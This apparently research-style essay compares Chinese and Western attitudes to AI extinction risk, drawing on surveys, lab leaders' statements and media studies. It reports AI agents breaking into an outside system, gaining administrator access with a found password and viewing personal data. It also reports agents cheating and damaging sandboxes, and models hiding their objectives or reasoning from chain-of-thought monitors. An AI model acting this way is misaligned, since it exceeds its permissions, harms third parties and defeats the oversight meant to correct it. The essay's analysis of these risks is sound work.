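The best-supported difference is about timing. In three surveys over seven years, researchers educated in Asia expected human-level AI sooner, most recently by about a decade. On extinction, the evidence is consistent with no difference or with slightly more worry among the Asian group. Among researchers who publish at international conferences, it seems unlikely that Western researchers are much more worried. It is unclear whether the same is true when the comparison is with Chinese researchers who don't publish there.

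In the forum post *AI Researcher Surveys with Similar Results to Katja Grace, 2024?*, AlexChalk (2025) asked for more recent surveys, and Grace replied that the results of a 2024 survey "should be out soon". Those results may help here, but they would need to separate China from the rest of Asia to be much use.

A survey designed for this purpose would cover three groups: researchers educated and working in China, those educated in China but working in the West, and those educated and working in the West. It would draw the first group partly from Chinese-language journals and company laboratories. If the second group answered like the third, that would suggest workplaces matter more than upbringing, though emigrants may already have differed from those who stayed. Half of the Chinese speakers, picked at random, would get the questions in English, to show whether translation changes the answers.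 A short quiz on concepts such as instrumental convergence would measure familiarity better than asking people whether they know the terms.

A survey comparing Chinese and Western AI researchers would not need an enormous sample. If 47 percent of one group and 37 percent of the other gave extinction at least a 10 percent chance, about 380 answers from each group would be enough for an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference. At a response rate of 15 percent, that means inviting about 2,500 people per group. A Chinese institute would have to help run the survey, since Chinese researchers may be wary of telling a foreign organisation what they think of their country's AI programme.

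Grace and her colleagues have put their anonymised data online. If the files include the country of each person's first degree, a first step would be to compare people who took that degree in China with those who took it in the United States, which anyone could do in an afternoon.

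## What Chinese and Western AI companies say about the danger

The leaders of America's top AI labs now say publicly that they could lose control of the AI they are building. Their Chinese counterparts want to build much the same technology but rarely discuss that danger. The companies' behavior differs less than their leaders' public statements do.

### OpenAI's leaders

OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), published an unusually technical warning, *An Alien Mind*, on 6 September 2026, two days before Jacob Coxon left Anthropic. He expects AI to do more and more of its own development over the next few years and worries that no one is prepared for the consequences.

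Developers have two main ways to give a model good values, and Pachocki thinks both are unreliable. One is to reward the model during training when its behaviour fits a set of written principles. This usually works, but the model may not apply the principles in situations unlike those it trained on. The OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face, for example, kept to a limit on manipulating people while ignoring other limits. The other is to choose training text that leads the model to think in decent ways. If developers then train it hard enough on difficult tasks, it can learn to use those thoughts to justify whatever gets the task done.

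OpenAI therefore relies heavily on reading the chain of thought that many models write out before they answer. If developers reward only the answer, training gives the model no direct incentive to keep bad intentions out of its reasoning, so a monitor can look for them there. But Pachocki reports that this method is becoming less reliable. Models now mix their reasoning with messages to people and other AIs, and developers do have to supervise those messages. Models are also getting better at manipulating their own reasoning and at solving problems without writing it out.

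Pachocki concludes that "no lab has solved alignment and monitoring to a sufficient degree" to keep going at full speed for much longer. He hopes for voluntary slowdowns, followed by mandatory safety standards that auditors or governments enforce. He never mentions extinction, but he writes about whether humans will "remain in control of the future", and losing that control is the other main existential risk.

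Yet OpenAI's list of priorities starts with an automated AI researcher, which would bring self-improving AI closer. Pachocki says OpenAI can't stay at the frontier without one, and that the world will need powerful, aligned AI to defend against dangerous AI. He may be right, but a lab that only wanted to win the race would give the same reasons.

Sam Altman, who set out those priorities with Pachocki, also wants to give everyone a personal AGI. Yet days before Coxon resigned, he and other OpenAI leaders said that AI was speeding into a scary, uncontrollable phase, according to Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026).

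The mandatory standards that Pachocki wants would depend on knowing how capable a model is. He writes that this is getting harder to tell, because AI's abilities don't match a person's and it is surpassing people at more kinds of work. Labs might therefore agree on a limit and not know when they had reached it.

### Anthropic's staff and its prospectus

In posts reproduced by Axios, Coxon wrote that American executives and senior researchers tone down their language for the press but "express fear privately". Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, agreed. He put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade at more than 10 percent and said Anthropic had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence. A third researcher, Samuel Marks, added that more senior employees are generally more worried.

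These people know the technology well, but they don't represent everyone who works on AI. Anthropic has a reputation for caring about safety, which attracts people who were already worried. Coxon had moved there from OpenAI for that reason. Marks was also giving his impression of his colleagues' views, not poll results.

Hubinger said the risk from current models was low, but he was worried about a superintelligence emerging from AI that helps to build its own successors, according to City AM's *Anthropic touts ‘strongest safeguards’ as AI warning dogs IPO push*.

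The accusation that such warnings are marketing doesn't fit Coxon very well. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reports that he resigned two months before he would have owned any shares in Anthropic, so he had nothing to gain from raising its value. The accusation fits Anthropic better. In Axios' *AI doomerism isn't on investors' list of worries* (2026), an analyst named Singh says that attention to the danger is "what you want" when a company is about to sell shares. The reasoning is that if AI is dangerous enough, companies and governments will have to buy more of it to defend themselves.

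Anthropic put the danger in its share prospectus, which became public on 26 October. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, quotes a warning that AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", and an acknowledgement that people "within our organization" share this concern. The company also told investors that:

- its models have become better at getting round some safety techniques, including by hiding their objectives, so its ability to measure their alignment may decline;
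- the models write a large and growing share of its code and do more and more of its safety research, so a misaligned model could undermine that research;
- the whole insurance industry might not have enough money to cover a catastrophic AI incident.

Legal caution can explain why Anthropic's prospectus mentions human extinction, but not the length of its warnings. Investors can sue over a risk that a company left out, so lawyers include even unlikely disasters, and Anthropic could hardly have omitted extinction after three of its researchers had warned of it publicly. But *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks* (Mills, 2026) reports that Anthropic's risk section runs to 69,800 words, compared with 15,600 for Meta's when Meta went public.

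According to Mills, Anthropic tells investors that its success depends largely on having the best models, and that their capabilities may advance faster than its safety measures. A company using fear purely as advertising would have little reason to tell investors this.

### Western leaders who disagree

*The AI Existential Risk Essays, US vs China* (Parekh, 2026) compares the views of ten Western figures and four Chinese ones. Nearly all the Western figures name loss of control as the main danger, but Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, names the concentration of power in an essay of August 2026. He wants to build superintelligence, and his remedy is to give billions of people a personal one. This would suit Meta, which already has billions of users, just as a slowdown would suit Anthropic if it preserved Anthropic's lead.

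Jensen Huang, who runs the chipmaker Nvidia, also rejects the call for a slowdown. According to IT之家's *华为徐直军回应“美国同行呼吁放缓AI开发”* (2026), a report on a Chinese technology site, Huang says that AI needs no new safety laws and that safety and speed don't conflict. He also told an American audience that nobody in China talks about AI doom. Zeng Yi and Andrew Yao have talked about it for years, so he is wrong about Chinese scientists, though he is much closer to the truth about the heads of Chinese companies.

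### What Chinese leaders say about AGI

Several Chinese company leaders have been as ambitious about AGI as any American. Qian collects many of their statements in *How China Hopes to Build AGI Through Self-Improvement*. Liang Wenfeng, the founder of DeepSeek, said in 2025 that his lab was betting on three routes to AGI: mathematics and coding, natural language, and models that also handle images and sound.

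Eddie Wu, the chief executive of Alibaba, told the company's cloud conference in September 2025 that AGI was only a starting point and superintelligence was the goal. He has also described how AI might get there. He says an AI that learns from existing data will eventually run out of things to learn, because the data contains only what people have already expressed. An AI at work in the physical world would keep getting new feedback, which it could use to improve its own data, training and design. Qian reports that Wu expects AI to improve itself through many such cycles. Wu describes this as an achievement, though it is close to what frightens Hubinger.

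Zhipu, known abroad as Z.ai, co-hosted a summit called AGI-Next in Beijing in January 2026. Zhipu's founder, Tang Jie, told the audience that computers can store more and search faster than people, and can write programs too complex for people to follow. He said that combining these abilities might produce superintelligence. According to the translation in ChinaTalk's *The All-Star Chinese AI Conversation of 2026*, he added that it would perhaps exceed humans "in certain areas". This claim is much weaker and less alarming than Yudkowsky's or Bostrom's.

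Tang also said that giving AI self-awareness was possible and worth exploring. But Zhang Bo, a scientist from the same university who gave the summit's closing remarks, has warned that a conscious AI could be catastrophic.

Yang Zhilin, the founder of Moonshot, came closest to discussing the danger. He told the summit about a conversation with Kimi, his company's chatbot, on why people should keep developing AGI. Kimi answered that giving up AGI would mean giving up the upper limit of human civilisation, and that fear must not stop progress. Yang seems to have considered the fear, at least briefly, and decided that it was not a good enough reason to stop.

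| Leader | Expects or wants AGI or superintelligence? | Fear expressed in the statements described here |
|---|---|---|
| Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI | Yes | Humans lose control of the future |
| Sam Altman, OpenAI | Yes | AI enters an uncontrollable phase |
| Jacob Coxon, formerly of Anthropic | Yes | AI kills everyone |
| Mark Zuckerberg, Meta | Yes | A few people gain too much power |
| Liang Wenfeng, DeepSeek | Yes | Agents behave unreliably, in a paper he co-wrote |
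| Eddie Wu, Alibaba | Yes | None |
| Tang Jie, Zhipu | Yes, though he defines superintelligence loosely | None |
| Yang Zhilin, Moonshot | Yes | Fear itself stops progress |
| Eric Xu, Huawei | Unclear | Risks that Chinese labs may not have met yet |

Most people in the table expect or want very capable AI, whichever country they work in. They differ mainly in the last column. A "none" there applies only to the speeches described above, and Wu or Tang may have said more elsewhere or may hold views they haven't stated.

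### Eric Xu's explanation

On 17 September, a reporter asked Huawei's rotating chairman, Eric Xu, about the American calls for a slowdown. Xu replied that American labs may be able to feel a "type of risk from AI" that Chinese developers cannot, Reuters reported in *Huawei's Xu says Chinese AI not powerful enough yet* (2026). He thought that American labs have so much computing power that only they know how advanced their models are, and that Chinese labs might therefore need to speed up until they could feel the risks too.

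The first half of this is plausible. Tang told the January summit that the gap with America might be widening, because the best American models are closed and outsiders underestimate them. Lin Junyang, who then led work on Alibaba's Qwen models, put American computing power at 10 to 100 times China's. Zilan Qian, a researcher at the Oxford China Policy Lab, similarly told the Wall Street Journal that people at American labs "may see more dangerous things", according to Stan (2026), in *‘Speed up their pace’*.

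Speeding up to feel the danger is harder to defend. If the danger is that people permanently lose control, a lab that waits to experience it will be too late to prevent it. Xu's advice makes more sense if problems appear gradually, since engineers learn a lot from watching a model fail. Pachocki similarly notes that progress on alignment has been closely tied to progress on AI in general, but he thinks the labs have now seen enough to justify slowing down.

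Commercial interest probably doesn't explain Xu's answer. Huawei, his employer, is China's main domestic supplier of AI computing equipment and would benefit from faster development, but he said the same day that it couldn't make enough equipment to meet existing demand.

According to IT之家's report on the Chinese version that Huawei published in October, Xu also said that Chinese developers may feel the same way as the leading American ones once they reach that level. He added that people need to balance development against risk and make sure that AI does good. Unlike the Global Times, he didn't call the American warnings a plot or an advertisement.

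### Self-improvement by another name

Qian argues that Westerners may miss what Chinese labs are doing because they look for the wrong terms. American labs talk about recursive self-improvement, by which they usually mean software that writes better software. Chinese has an equivalent term (递归自我改进), but Chinese researchers have little reason to use it.

Qian gives two examples. The Shanghai Innovation Institute, a state-backed lab, published research in September 2025 on a system that records how its agents use tools and feeds the records back into training. The institute called this a "self-evolving closed loop" (自进化闭环) and said the system had discovered more than 100 new neural network designs in two days. MiniMax, which its Chinese peers consider purely commercial, announced in February 2026 that AI was producing 80 percent of its new code. Neither organisation mentioned recursive self-improvement.

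She doesn't think Chinese labs are hiding anything. Every AI company wants to automate its programming, whatever it believes about AGI, and a Chinese lab benefits from describing its work in terms of the government's AI+ plan.

Her examples are weaker evidence of what the labs have achieved. An AI that writes 80 percent of a company's code may still depend on people to decide what the code should do, and a program can generate 100 network designs, none of them important. But American labs describe the same sort of work as early self-improvement, so the comparison is fair even if both sides are exaggerating.

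The difference in vocabulary also affects how dangerous the work seems. Many Chinese researchers expect AGI to need a body, or at least a lot of contact with the physical world. Zhang Peng, Zhipu's chief executive, describes an AI "brain" that controls hands and feet, sees what happens and learns from the result. Robots take time to move about, and they break things, so Qian expects AI to improve far more slowly this way than in the American version, where the improvement happens in software. Someone who expects slower improvement has less reason to fear a sudden loss of control.

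This makes it harder to measure concern by searching for keywords. A search like Wasil and Durgin's would miss an engineer who described an AI improving itself as a "closed loop", and might also miss an engineer who was worried about such self-improvement.

### What the companies do

Many leading American labs have published frameworks for handling dangerous capabilities. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework and Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy require each company to test its models and strengthen its safeguards as the models become more capable. These promises are voluntary, and Pachocki wants them made mandatory for everyone.

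The Chinese company Zhipu signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at the Seoul summit in May 2024, alongside OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta. The signatories agreed to set thresholds for severe risks, and not to develop or release a model if they could not keep its risks below those thresholds. In December 2024, 17 Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Alibaba and Huawei, signed a separate set of AI Safety Commitments (人工智能安全承诺) organised by China's AI Industry Alliance. They promised to set up safety teams, test their models by attacking them, protect data and be open about what the models can do. These promises are sensible, but a company could keep nearly all of them without considering whether it might lose control of its AI.

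China's closest equivalent to the American frameworks is the Frontier AI Risk Management Framework, published in July 2025 by Concordia AI and the Shanghai AI Laboratory, a research institute. It sets "red lines" for unacceptable risks and "yellow lines" as early warnings, and it covers loss of control as well as misuse. Clark's remark about a "1:1 overlap" with American tests was about this laboratory's work. The framework doesn't bind DeepSeek or Alibaba.

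DeepSeek has since gone further than its public statements suggest. It commissioned Concordia AI to test whether its V4 Pro model could escape human control, as Stan (2026) reports in *DeepSeek tests whether V4 Pro could escape control*. The test found some gains, but also that people could bypass the model's safeguards. The result calls for some caution because DeepSeek paid for the test. The payment also suggests that DeepSeek's interest is serious, since a company that considered loss of control a fantasy would probably not have funded the work.

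Two months earlier, DeepSeek had described misbehaving agents in a technical paper, *DeepSeek Elastic Compute (DSec)* (Yan, Luo and colleagues, 2026). Liang is the last of more than 130 authors. The paper presents the company's system for training agents in sandboxes, or sealed-off computing environments. The system runs about three million sandboxes a day and can run more than 380,000 at once, according to *DeepSeek最新智能体论文* (范, 2026), a Chinese news report on the paper. An agent in a sandbox might read some code, change it, run tests and try again.

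Some of the agents cheated by looking for unexpected ways to find the answer instead of solving the task, and others damaged the environment they were working in. The company's engineers responded by isolating the agents better and restricting what they could do. American developers have reported the same kind of behaviour from agents.

The paper describes agent behaviour as "untrustworthy", which Thorbecke highlights as a sign that Chinese companies are aware of the danger. The researchers were worried about a narrower danger, that an agent would spoil the training or crash the system. Engineers who build sandboxes routinely treat whatever is inside as untrustworthy, including ordinary software with bugs, and Liang's name on the paper doesn't show that he fears extinction.

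The same paper supports Qian's point about vocabulary. 范 reports that DeepSeek is setting up a process in which agents build training environments, new agents train in them, and the resulting stronger agents build more environments. This is a modest form of AI helping to improve AI, and the news report calls it a production "closed loop" (闭环).

Chinese developers who argue for releasing a model's weights say, among other things, that security teams can inspect the model, modify it and use it for defence, according to The Straits Times. This argument is about cyberattacks and doesn't show whether the developers worry that a model might act against people by itself.

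A Chinese model also got around a test environment in 2026, according to The Straits Times. This weakens Xu's explanation a little, because Chinese labs have had some of the same problems as OpenAI, though they may not have had the most alarming ones.

The American companies have done more to disclose their models' misbehaviour. Reuters reports that OpenAI promised in September to publish regular accounts of unexpected or unauthorised behaviour by its models. Anthropic disclosed in its prospectus that a model had used a password it found to gain administrator access to an outside system, then changed settings and viewed someone's personal information. DeepSeek also gave an honest account of agents cheating, but in a paper about computing infrastructure that few people outside the industry would read.

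### Less worried, or less free to say so

Chinese company leaders might be quiet because they aren't very worried. Xu said roughly this about Chinese developers, and Yang's comment about fear suggests it too. People who expect AI to improve slowly, through contact with the physical world, would also have less reason to worry.

Chinese executives might instead be worried but have little reason, or little freedom, to say so. American companies can gain from frightening talk, as Singh pointed out, and their staff can resign in public and be admired for it. A Chinese executive who endorsed a slowdown in September would have sided with Amodei in the same week that the Global Times attacked his essay. That would be especially difficult for Zhipu, which sells mainly to state customers.

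Lack of freedom can't be the whole explanation, because Chinese people can say that AI is dangerous. Yao has signed a call to prohibit superintelligence, and Xu suggested in public that Chinese companies might one day share the Americans' fears, an answer that Huawei then published. Chinese people probably have less freedom to say that China should slow down, and a company leader has more to lose by saying it than a professor does.

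The companies' actions are better evidence of their views than their silence, and DeepSeek's actions are the strongest sign of at least some worry. Its leaders have published nothing like *An Alien Mind*, but they paid outsiders to test its model for loss of control. They may have been preparing for regulation, since China is drafting a mandatory safety standard for agents. In that case, the test reflects the government's concern more than DeepSeek's. Even so, some people at the company now know how the model behaved.

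Coxon claims that American executives are more afraid in private than they sound in the press. If that is true, public statements understate concern even in a country where it is safe to express it. Nobody has published a similar account of what Liang or Wu says in private. Zhipu's share prospectus might be a useful substitute, because a company asking investors for money has a legal reason to mention risks that its founder leaves out of his speeches.

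The two explanations also lead to different predictions. If Xu is right, the leaders of Chinese AI companies should start to sound like Pachocki as their models catch up with today's American ones. If politics is keeping them quiet, they will keep giving optimistic speeches even as they commission more tests like DeepSeek's.

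## How media in China and the West tell the story

Most people hear about AI companies' hopes and warnings through the news or social media. North American news coverage of AI is more pessimistic than Chinese coverage, but human extinction makes up a small part of the coverage wherever researchers have counted it. Nobody appears to have compared how often Chinese-language and Western newspapers mention extinction.

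### What researchers have counted

*The Many Morals of AI* (Piper and Pearman, 2026) is the closest comparison of Chinese and Western news, though it uses articles in English. *Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms* (Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos, 2025) counts stories about existential risk, but few of its articles came from China. The most useful figures on discussion in Chinese are older and come from *Online public discourse on artificial intelligence and ethics in China* (Mao and Shi-Kupfer, 2021), which covers posts on WeChat and on Zhihu, a question-and-answer site.

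| Study | Material and period | Coding | Extinction, or the nearest category | Other results |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Piper and Pearman | 8,924 English articles on AI from 12 outlets, January 2022 to September 2024 | GPT-4o and Gemini name the moral of each story | Not counted | Negative tone in 33% of North American articles and about 13% of Chinese ones |
| Allaham and colleagues | 16,312 English articles reporting harm from AI, from 27 countries, January 2022 to October 2024 | GPT-4o sorts the harms, after two authors coded a sample | 7.2% of articles overall, 9.0% in Europe, 6.7% in North America | Economic harm, including lost jobs: 25.3%. Deception and manipulation: 18.5% |
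| Mao and Shi-Kupfer | 395 WeChat articles and 372 Zhihu posts on AI ethics, 2014 to 2020 | By hand | "Concerns for humanity": 10.3% of concerns on WeChat, 9.1% on Zhihu | Jobs: 8% and 11.7% of concerns. Hope of social benefits: 7% and 11.6% of posts |

The evidence is thin partly because research on AI news has rarely focused on risks, as *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media* (2025) points out.

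The 7.2 percent is a share of the articles that report some harm, and it amounts to less than 3 percent of all 42,853 AI articles that Allaham and colleagues collected. Even that is probably a little high, because in the sample that people also coded, a quarter of the harms GPT-4o labelled existential belonged in other categories. The researchers' instructions to the model also define existential threats as inequality in access to AI, apparently through a copying error, so the model must have relied mostly on the category's name.

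These figures stop in 2024 and mostly leave out articles behind paywalls, so they miss the alarm of September 2026. But they are evidence against the idea that Westerners fear extinction because it dominates their newspapers. They can't be compared with a Chinese figure, since only 549 of the 42,853 articles came from China and the study doesn't report those separately.

Piper and Pearman asked two language models to state each story's moral and reduce it to a few keywords. In the North American newspapers, which included the Wall Street Journal and the Washington Post, the morals were unusually likely to involve risk, greed or exploitation, and less likely to involve progress or cooperation. The study's regression results imply that about 58 percent of North American articles had at least one cautionary keyword, compared with about 39 percent of Chinese articles. These keywords include "privacy",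 "fairness" and "trust", so a story about a biased hiring program would count as cautionary.

The paper attributes most of the gap to the generally more negative tone of North American news. Articles that weren't mainly about AI were also more negative there, and adjusting for tone reduced the gap between North America and the other regions from 15 percentage points to 5.

This explanation works less well for China. In the same regression results, the Chinese outlets were negative in about 24 percent of their other articles but only 13 percent of those on AI. Even after the adjustment for tone, Chinese articles were the least cautionary of any region's. These findings are somewhat uncertain because the published question on tone is about how a story presents AI, which makes it an odd question for articles on other subjects.

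The Chinese outlets were the South China Morning Post, a Hong Kong newspaper, and China Daily, which the state publishes in English largely for foreigners. Neither is a good guide to what people in mainland China read. *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* (2025), a review of research, describes a 2024 analysis by Van Noort of China's state-aligned media more broadly. It found that these media stressed national pride and optimism and almost entirely left out risk.

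Other Chinese journalism is less optimistic. According to Sixth Tone's *How Does Chinese Media Write About AI?*, Chinese outlets have published dozens of investigations into AI's effects on people's lives and work. Unlike extinction, these effects are already happening, so reporters can investigate them.

The social media posts that Mao and Shi-Kupfer studied express even more worry. Of the WeChat articles, 27 percent mainly stressed risks and 7 percent mainly stressed benefits. On Zhihu, the figures were 39 and 19 percent. But the researchers had searched for "AI ethics" and "AI morality", which would tend to find worried people. Their category "concerns for humanity" also covers more than extinction, including fears that AI will make people isolated or less human. One Zhihu user wasn't afraid of AI replacing humans, and argued that civilisation could best survive by moving "from carbon-based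 to silicon-based".

Studies of posts on Weibo, a Chinese platform similar to X, give the same impression. *AI冲击何以引发职业焦虑?*, which covers posts about AI and unemployment from November 2022 to December 2024, found mostly negative feeling. *Affective counterpublics under constraint* (Zhang, 2025) analysed 20,037 posts on AI ethics from August 2023 to January 2025. Institutions wrote about complying with the rules, while ordinary users were emotional and often satirical. *The Absence of ChatGPT’s Presence*, by Zhou, Wang and colleagues, found enthusiasm mixed with ethical and legal worries, and much discussion of how to get round restrictions on foreign models.

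Western coverage of AI used to be more optimistic. *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* cites an analysis of New York Times articles from 1986 to 2016, which found that they were largely optimistic in the earlier decades and more critical later. The University of Manchester's *Less hype, more drama* reports that coverage in the New York Times, a Dutch newspaper and a Brazilian newspaper was more critical between 2020 and 2023 than people had assumed.

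### The paperclip story in Chinese

The paperclip maximiser is well known among English speakers who follow technology. VoxEU's *AI and the paperclip problem* notes that it led to a popular iPhone game in which the player is the AI.

The paperclip thought experiment is harder to trace in Chinese. 回形针 (*huixingzhen*) is the ordinary word for a paperclip, and until 2021 it was also the name of a popular science video channel. Searches for Chinese pages about the thought experiment return almost only English ones. That suggests the story isn't widely known in China, though search engines outside China cover Chinese forums badly.

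Chinese readers can find the example in Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, which came out in Chinese in 2015. Mao and Shi-Kupfer found that WeChat authors often cited the book, but nearly half of the WeChat articles they analysed were by researchers in AI ethics and governance. Zhihu users, who were mostly members of the public, seldom cited foreign books.

Some of the Chinese public came across the same idea in a story that doesn't involve paperclips. In 2015 a Zhihu writer called 谢熊猫君 translated a long essay on superintelligence from the American blog Wait But Why, and the translation spread widely. In the story, a company tells a machine to practise writing friendly notes to customers. The machine becomes superintelligent, kills everyone and carries on writing notes.

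More technical translations exist, but they probably have few readers. Yudkowsky's institute hosts a Chinese version of his 2006 paper on AI and global risk, 人工智能作为全球风险中的积极和负面因素, which opens by warning that the greatest danger is people concluding too early that they understand AI. Xiaohu Zhu translated Bostrom's paper on the "vulnerable world hypothesis" and recommends it in his foreword as an argument for better global governance.

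Popular books give the danger less space. In Wan Weigang's 拐点 ("Turning Point"), a Chinese guide to life with AI, one of about 20 chapters is on the worries that follow once AI has "taken over" society. Most of the others are about subjects like business, education and leadership.

An essay by 马四维 explains Yudkowsky and Soares's *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* in much more alarming terms. It compares a modern AI to a foetus growing in a greenhouse of data and computing power, whose makers know how to grow it but not what it has become. The essay is on Substack, an American platform, so many of its readers may live outside mainland China.

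### Hawking, Hinton and science fiction

Famous foreigners have also warned Chinese audiences about AI in person or by video. In April 2017 Stephen Hawking told a technology conference in Beijing that powerful AI would be "either the best thing, or the worst, ever to happen to humanity". 知识分子, a Chinese science outlet, published the speech in Chinese and English, along with his answers to questions from Chinese scientists, investors and internet users.

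Hinton's visit to Shanghai in July 2025 drew a lot of attention. He compared developing AI to keeping a tiger cub, which is charming when young but dangerous when grown, and Yicai Global, part of a state-owned Shanghai media group, put the risk of an AI takeover in its headline. Yet Old North Whale Review's *Why the West Fears AI and China Doesn’t* (July 2026) says that Hinton's warnings have rarely led to serious discussion in China, among the public or in the industry. According to the essay, people there treat AI as a threat to jobs or an opportunity, and some use the fear of it to sell courses to anxious office workers.

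This is one writer's impression, but it is consistent with the research on Weibo, where job losses stirred a lot of emotion. News coverage of a speech doesn't show that anyone argued about it afterwards. The claim is too strong when applied to Chinese scientists, though, several of whom have signed statements alongside Hinton.

People sometimes cite Chinese science fiction as a reason for optimism. openDemocracy traces a patriotic tradition back to *The Future of New China*, an unfinished novel by the reformer Liang Qichao, who went into exile in Japan in 1898. Liang imagined China as a superpower to lift people's spirits and persuade them that science mattered. China is also dominant in Han Song's much later novel *2066: Red Star Over America*.

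But Chinese audiences are also used to stories about the end of humanity. In Liu Cixin's *The Three-Body Problem* and its sequels, the main threat comes from aliens. In the *Wandering Earth* films, based on another of Liu's stories, the threats are a dying sun and an AI called MOSS. In the first film (2019), MOSS abandons the Earth to save a space station carrying human embryos. In the second (2023), it concludes that the best way to preserve human civilisation is to destroy humanity.

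MOSS, the AI in the *Wandering Earth* films, resembles the paperclip maximiser because it pursues a respectable goal in a way its makers would hate. Each film earned more than 4 billion yuan in China, so tens of millions of people have watched a misaligned AI turn against humanity. Fear of AI can also come directly from science fiction. Mao and Shi-Kupfer found that users of the Chinese question-and-answer site Zhihu who worried about AI threatening humanity often cited Western works such as the film *The Matrix* and the British series *Black Mirror*.

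### Two state media items and an American one

State media have published both serious warnings about AI and cheerful promotion of it. In the *People's Daily* interview of February 2026, Zeng Yi argued for slowing the development of superintelligence. The excerpts in China Daily begin by distinguishing superintelligence from AGI, which they describe as an "information processing tool" with broad prospects. A reader could therefore accept his argument and still support the government's plan to put AI everywhere.

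The excerpts also match China's diplomatic positions. They warn against an "arms race", say that countries with advanced AI have a greater duty to prevent reckless development, and recommend China's Global AI Governance Initiative to the world. This overlap may have made the interview easier to publish.

Xinhua's *Why do Chinese take a more optimistic view of AI?* (2026) is a short English video released on 6 September, the day OpenAI's chief scientist published *An Alien Mind*. The accompanying text cites a survey in which 69 percent of Chinese respondents saw more benefits than risks, and suggests practical benefits, stronger legal safeguards and "a society accustomed to rapid change" as reasons. The text mentions no dangers, so the optimism seems reasonable.

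The two items don't contradict each other, because one is about superintelligence and the other about AI in everyday life. But cheerful coverage is probably much more common. China Media Project describes a *People's Daily* front page that celebrated AI under a red banner about Xi's concern and the results it had produced. Lingua Sinica's *AI for Human Propaganda* reports that official talk of "authenticity" in the media is really about positivity, and that discussion of AI's impact on the media focuses almost entirely on how it helps production.

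The New York Times published *Where Are China's A.I. Doomers?* in March 2026. It cites the same 69 percent figure, and its explanations include all three of Xinhua's: AI is useful in daily life, some parents trust it because they think the government wouldn't allow anything harmful, and China has modernised so quickly that people are used to upheaval. The article also gives explanations that Xinhua would not, such as censorship and China's ban on independent trade unions. In the West, such unions have been among AI's loudest critics.

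Hardly any of the article is about AI ending humanity, although it uses the word "doomers". It opens with Seedance 2.0, a video generator that alarmed Hollywood but didn't worry the Chinese director Jia Zhangke, who made a short film with it. The rest is mostly about jobs, chatbots and national pride. The article quotes none of the Chinese scientists who have warned of extinction, so its American readers could easily conclude that nobody in China fears it.

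### Whether censors remove talk of extinction

The *New York Times* article gives two examples of the state discouraging pessimism. One is the deleted posts about self-driving crashes. The other is that state media compared taxi drivers' worries about their jobs to those of the Luddites, the English textile workers who smashed machines in the 1810s. Neither example concerns extinction, and the newspaper writes only that officials "may also be silencing" pessimists.

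There is no good evidence that censors target talk of human extinction, and a fair amount of evidence suggests they don't. State newspapers printed Zeng's warnings in 2023 and 2026. Hawking's speech appeared in full. A state-owned company, China Film, helped produce the *Wandering Earth* films. This doesn't prove that censors leave ordinary users alone, since an editor at the *People's Daily* has more protection than someone posting on Weibo, and a deleted post leaves little trace.

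For a study published in 2013, Gary King, Jennifer Pan and Margaret Roberts saved millions of Chinese posts as soon as they appeared and later checked which ones had been deleted. They found that censors often left harsh criticism of the government online but removed posts that might lead to collective action. If that still holds, a post saying that superintelligence will kill everyone would usually stay online, but a call to protest outside DeepSeek's offices would not. Nobody seems to have run a similar study of posts about AI and extinction.

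Criticism may also be safer when it is about foreign AI. Mao and Shi-Kupfer found that most examples of biased AI discussed on WeChat came from abroad, such as an Amazon recruiting tool that favoured men. The Chinese examples were about commercial platforms charging customers different prices. Writers may have chosen foreign cases out of caution, or because those cases were better documented. Talk of extinction is mostly abstract and often about American labs, so tolerance of it doesn't show that people could say the same about a particular Chinese company.

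The state can also drown out worries without deleting them. Mao and Shi-Kupfer note that it uses open propaganda and hired commentators to guide opinion online, and that earlier research found that WeChat articles on AI largely followed the state media's emphasis on economic benefits. So censorship and propaganda probably explain part of China's optimism about AI products. They are a much weaker explanation for any lack of fear about extinction, because people can still read the warnings.

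### Whether people hide their fears from pollsters

Chinese respondents might also fear extinction and not admit it. Political scientists test for this kind of concealment with a list experiment, which works as follows:

1. Researchers randomly divide respondents into two groups.
2. One group sees a list of, say, four harmless statements. Each person reports how many they agree with, but not which ones.
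3. The other group sees the same four statements plus a sensitive one, such as "AI could end humanity".
4. Researchers subtract the first group's average from the second's. If the averages are 1.8 and 2.1, the difference is 0.3, so about 30 percent agree with the sensitive statement.

Nobody can tell what an individual thinks, unless that person agrees with everything on the list or with nothing. Researchers then compare the result with the answers to a direct question. If 17 percent agreed when asked directly, that would suggest that 13 percent of people were hiding their opinion.

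The method is imprecise. If the number of statements people agree with has a standard deviation of about 1, and each group has 1,000 people, the margin of error is 1.96 × √(1/1,000 + 1/1,000), or about 9 percentage points. Asking all 2,000 people directly would give a margin of about 2 percentage points. Careless respondents can also distort the result, for example by choosing a number in the middle regardless of what the list contains.

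List experiments on political questions in China have found that many people hide their views. Darrel Robinson and Marcus Tannenberg (2019) measured support for the regime in four ways, and each time it was about 25 percentage points lower in the list experiment than in direct answers. Erin Baggott Carter, Brett Carter and Stephen Schick (2024) found that more than 90 percent of respondents supported the Communist Party when asked directly, but 50 to 70 percent did in list experiments.

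Neither study asked about AI, but concealment on that scale would change the comparison with America. In the student survey that the Jamestown Foundation published, 17 percent agreed that AI could threaten humanity. If another 25 percent had hidden that opinion, the true figure would be 42 percent, close to the 44 percent of Americans who told YouGov in 2023 that extinction was likely. The students had some reason to be careful, because they were paid through WeChat, which links accounts to real identities.

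Chinese respondents are probably much less likely to hide their views on extinction than their views on the Party. A student who says that AI is dangerous isn't criticising the government, and Xi himself talks about losing control of AI. In Zeng and Sun's 2021 survey, 68 percent said that strong AI posed an existential risk. And 85 percent of the students asked for regulation, which they would be unlikely to do if they thought it was safe to express only enthusiasm.

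A list experiment would not detect every hidden fear. Zilan Qian argues in Asterisk that for people who lived through China's mass layoffs of the 1990s, optimism and fear "can look identical from the outside". A worker who rushes to learn AI tools for fear of losing their job can honestly say that AI does more good than harm.

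## Why attitudes differ

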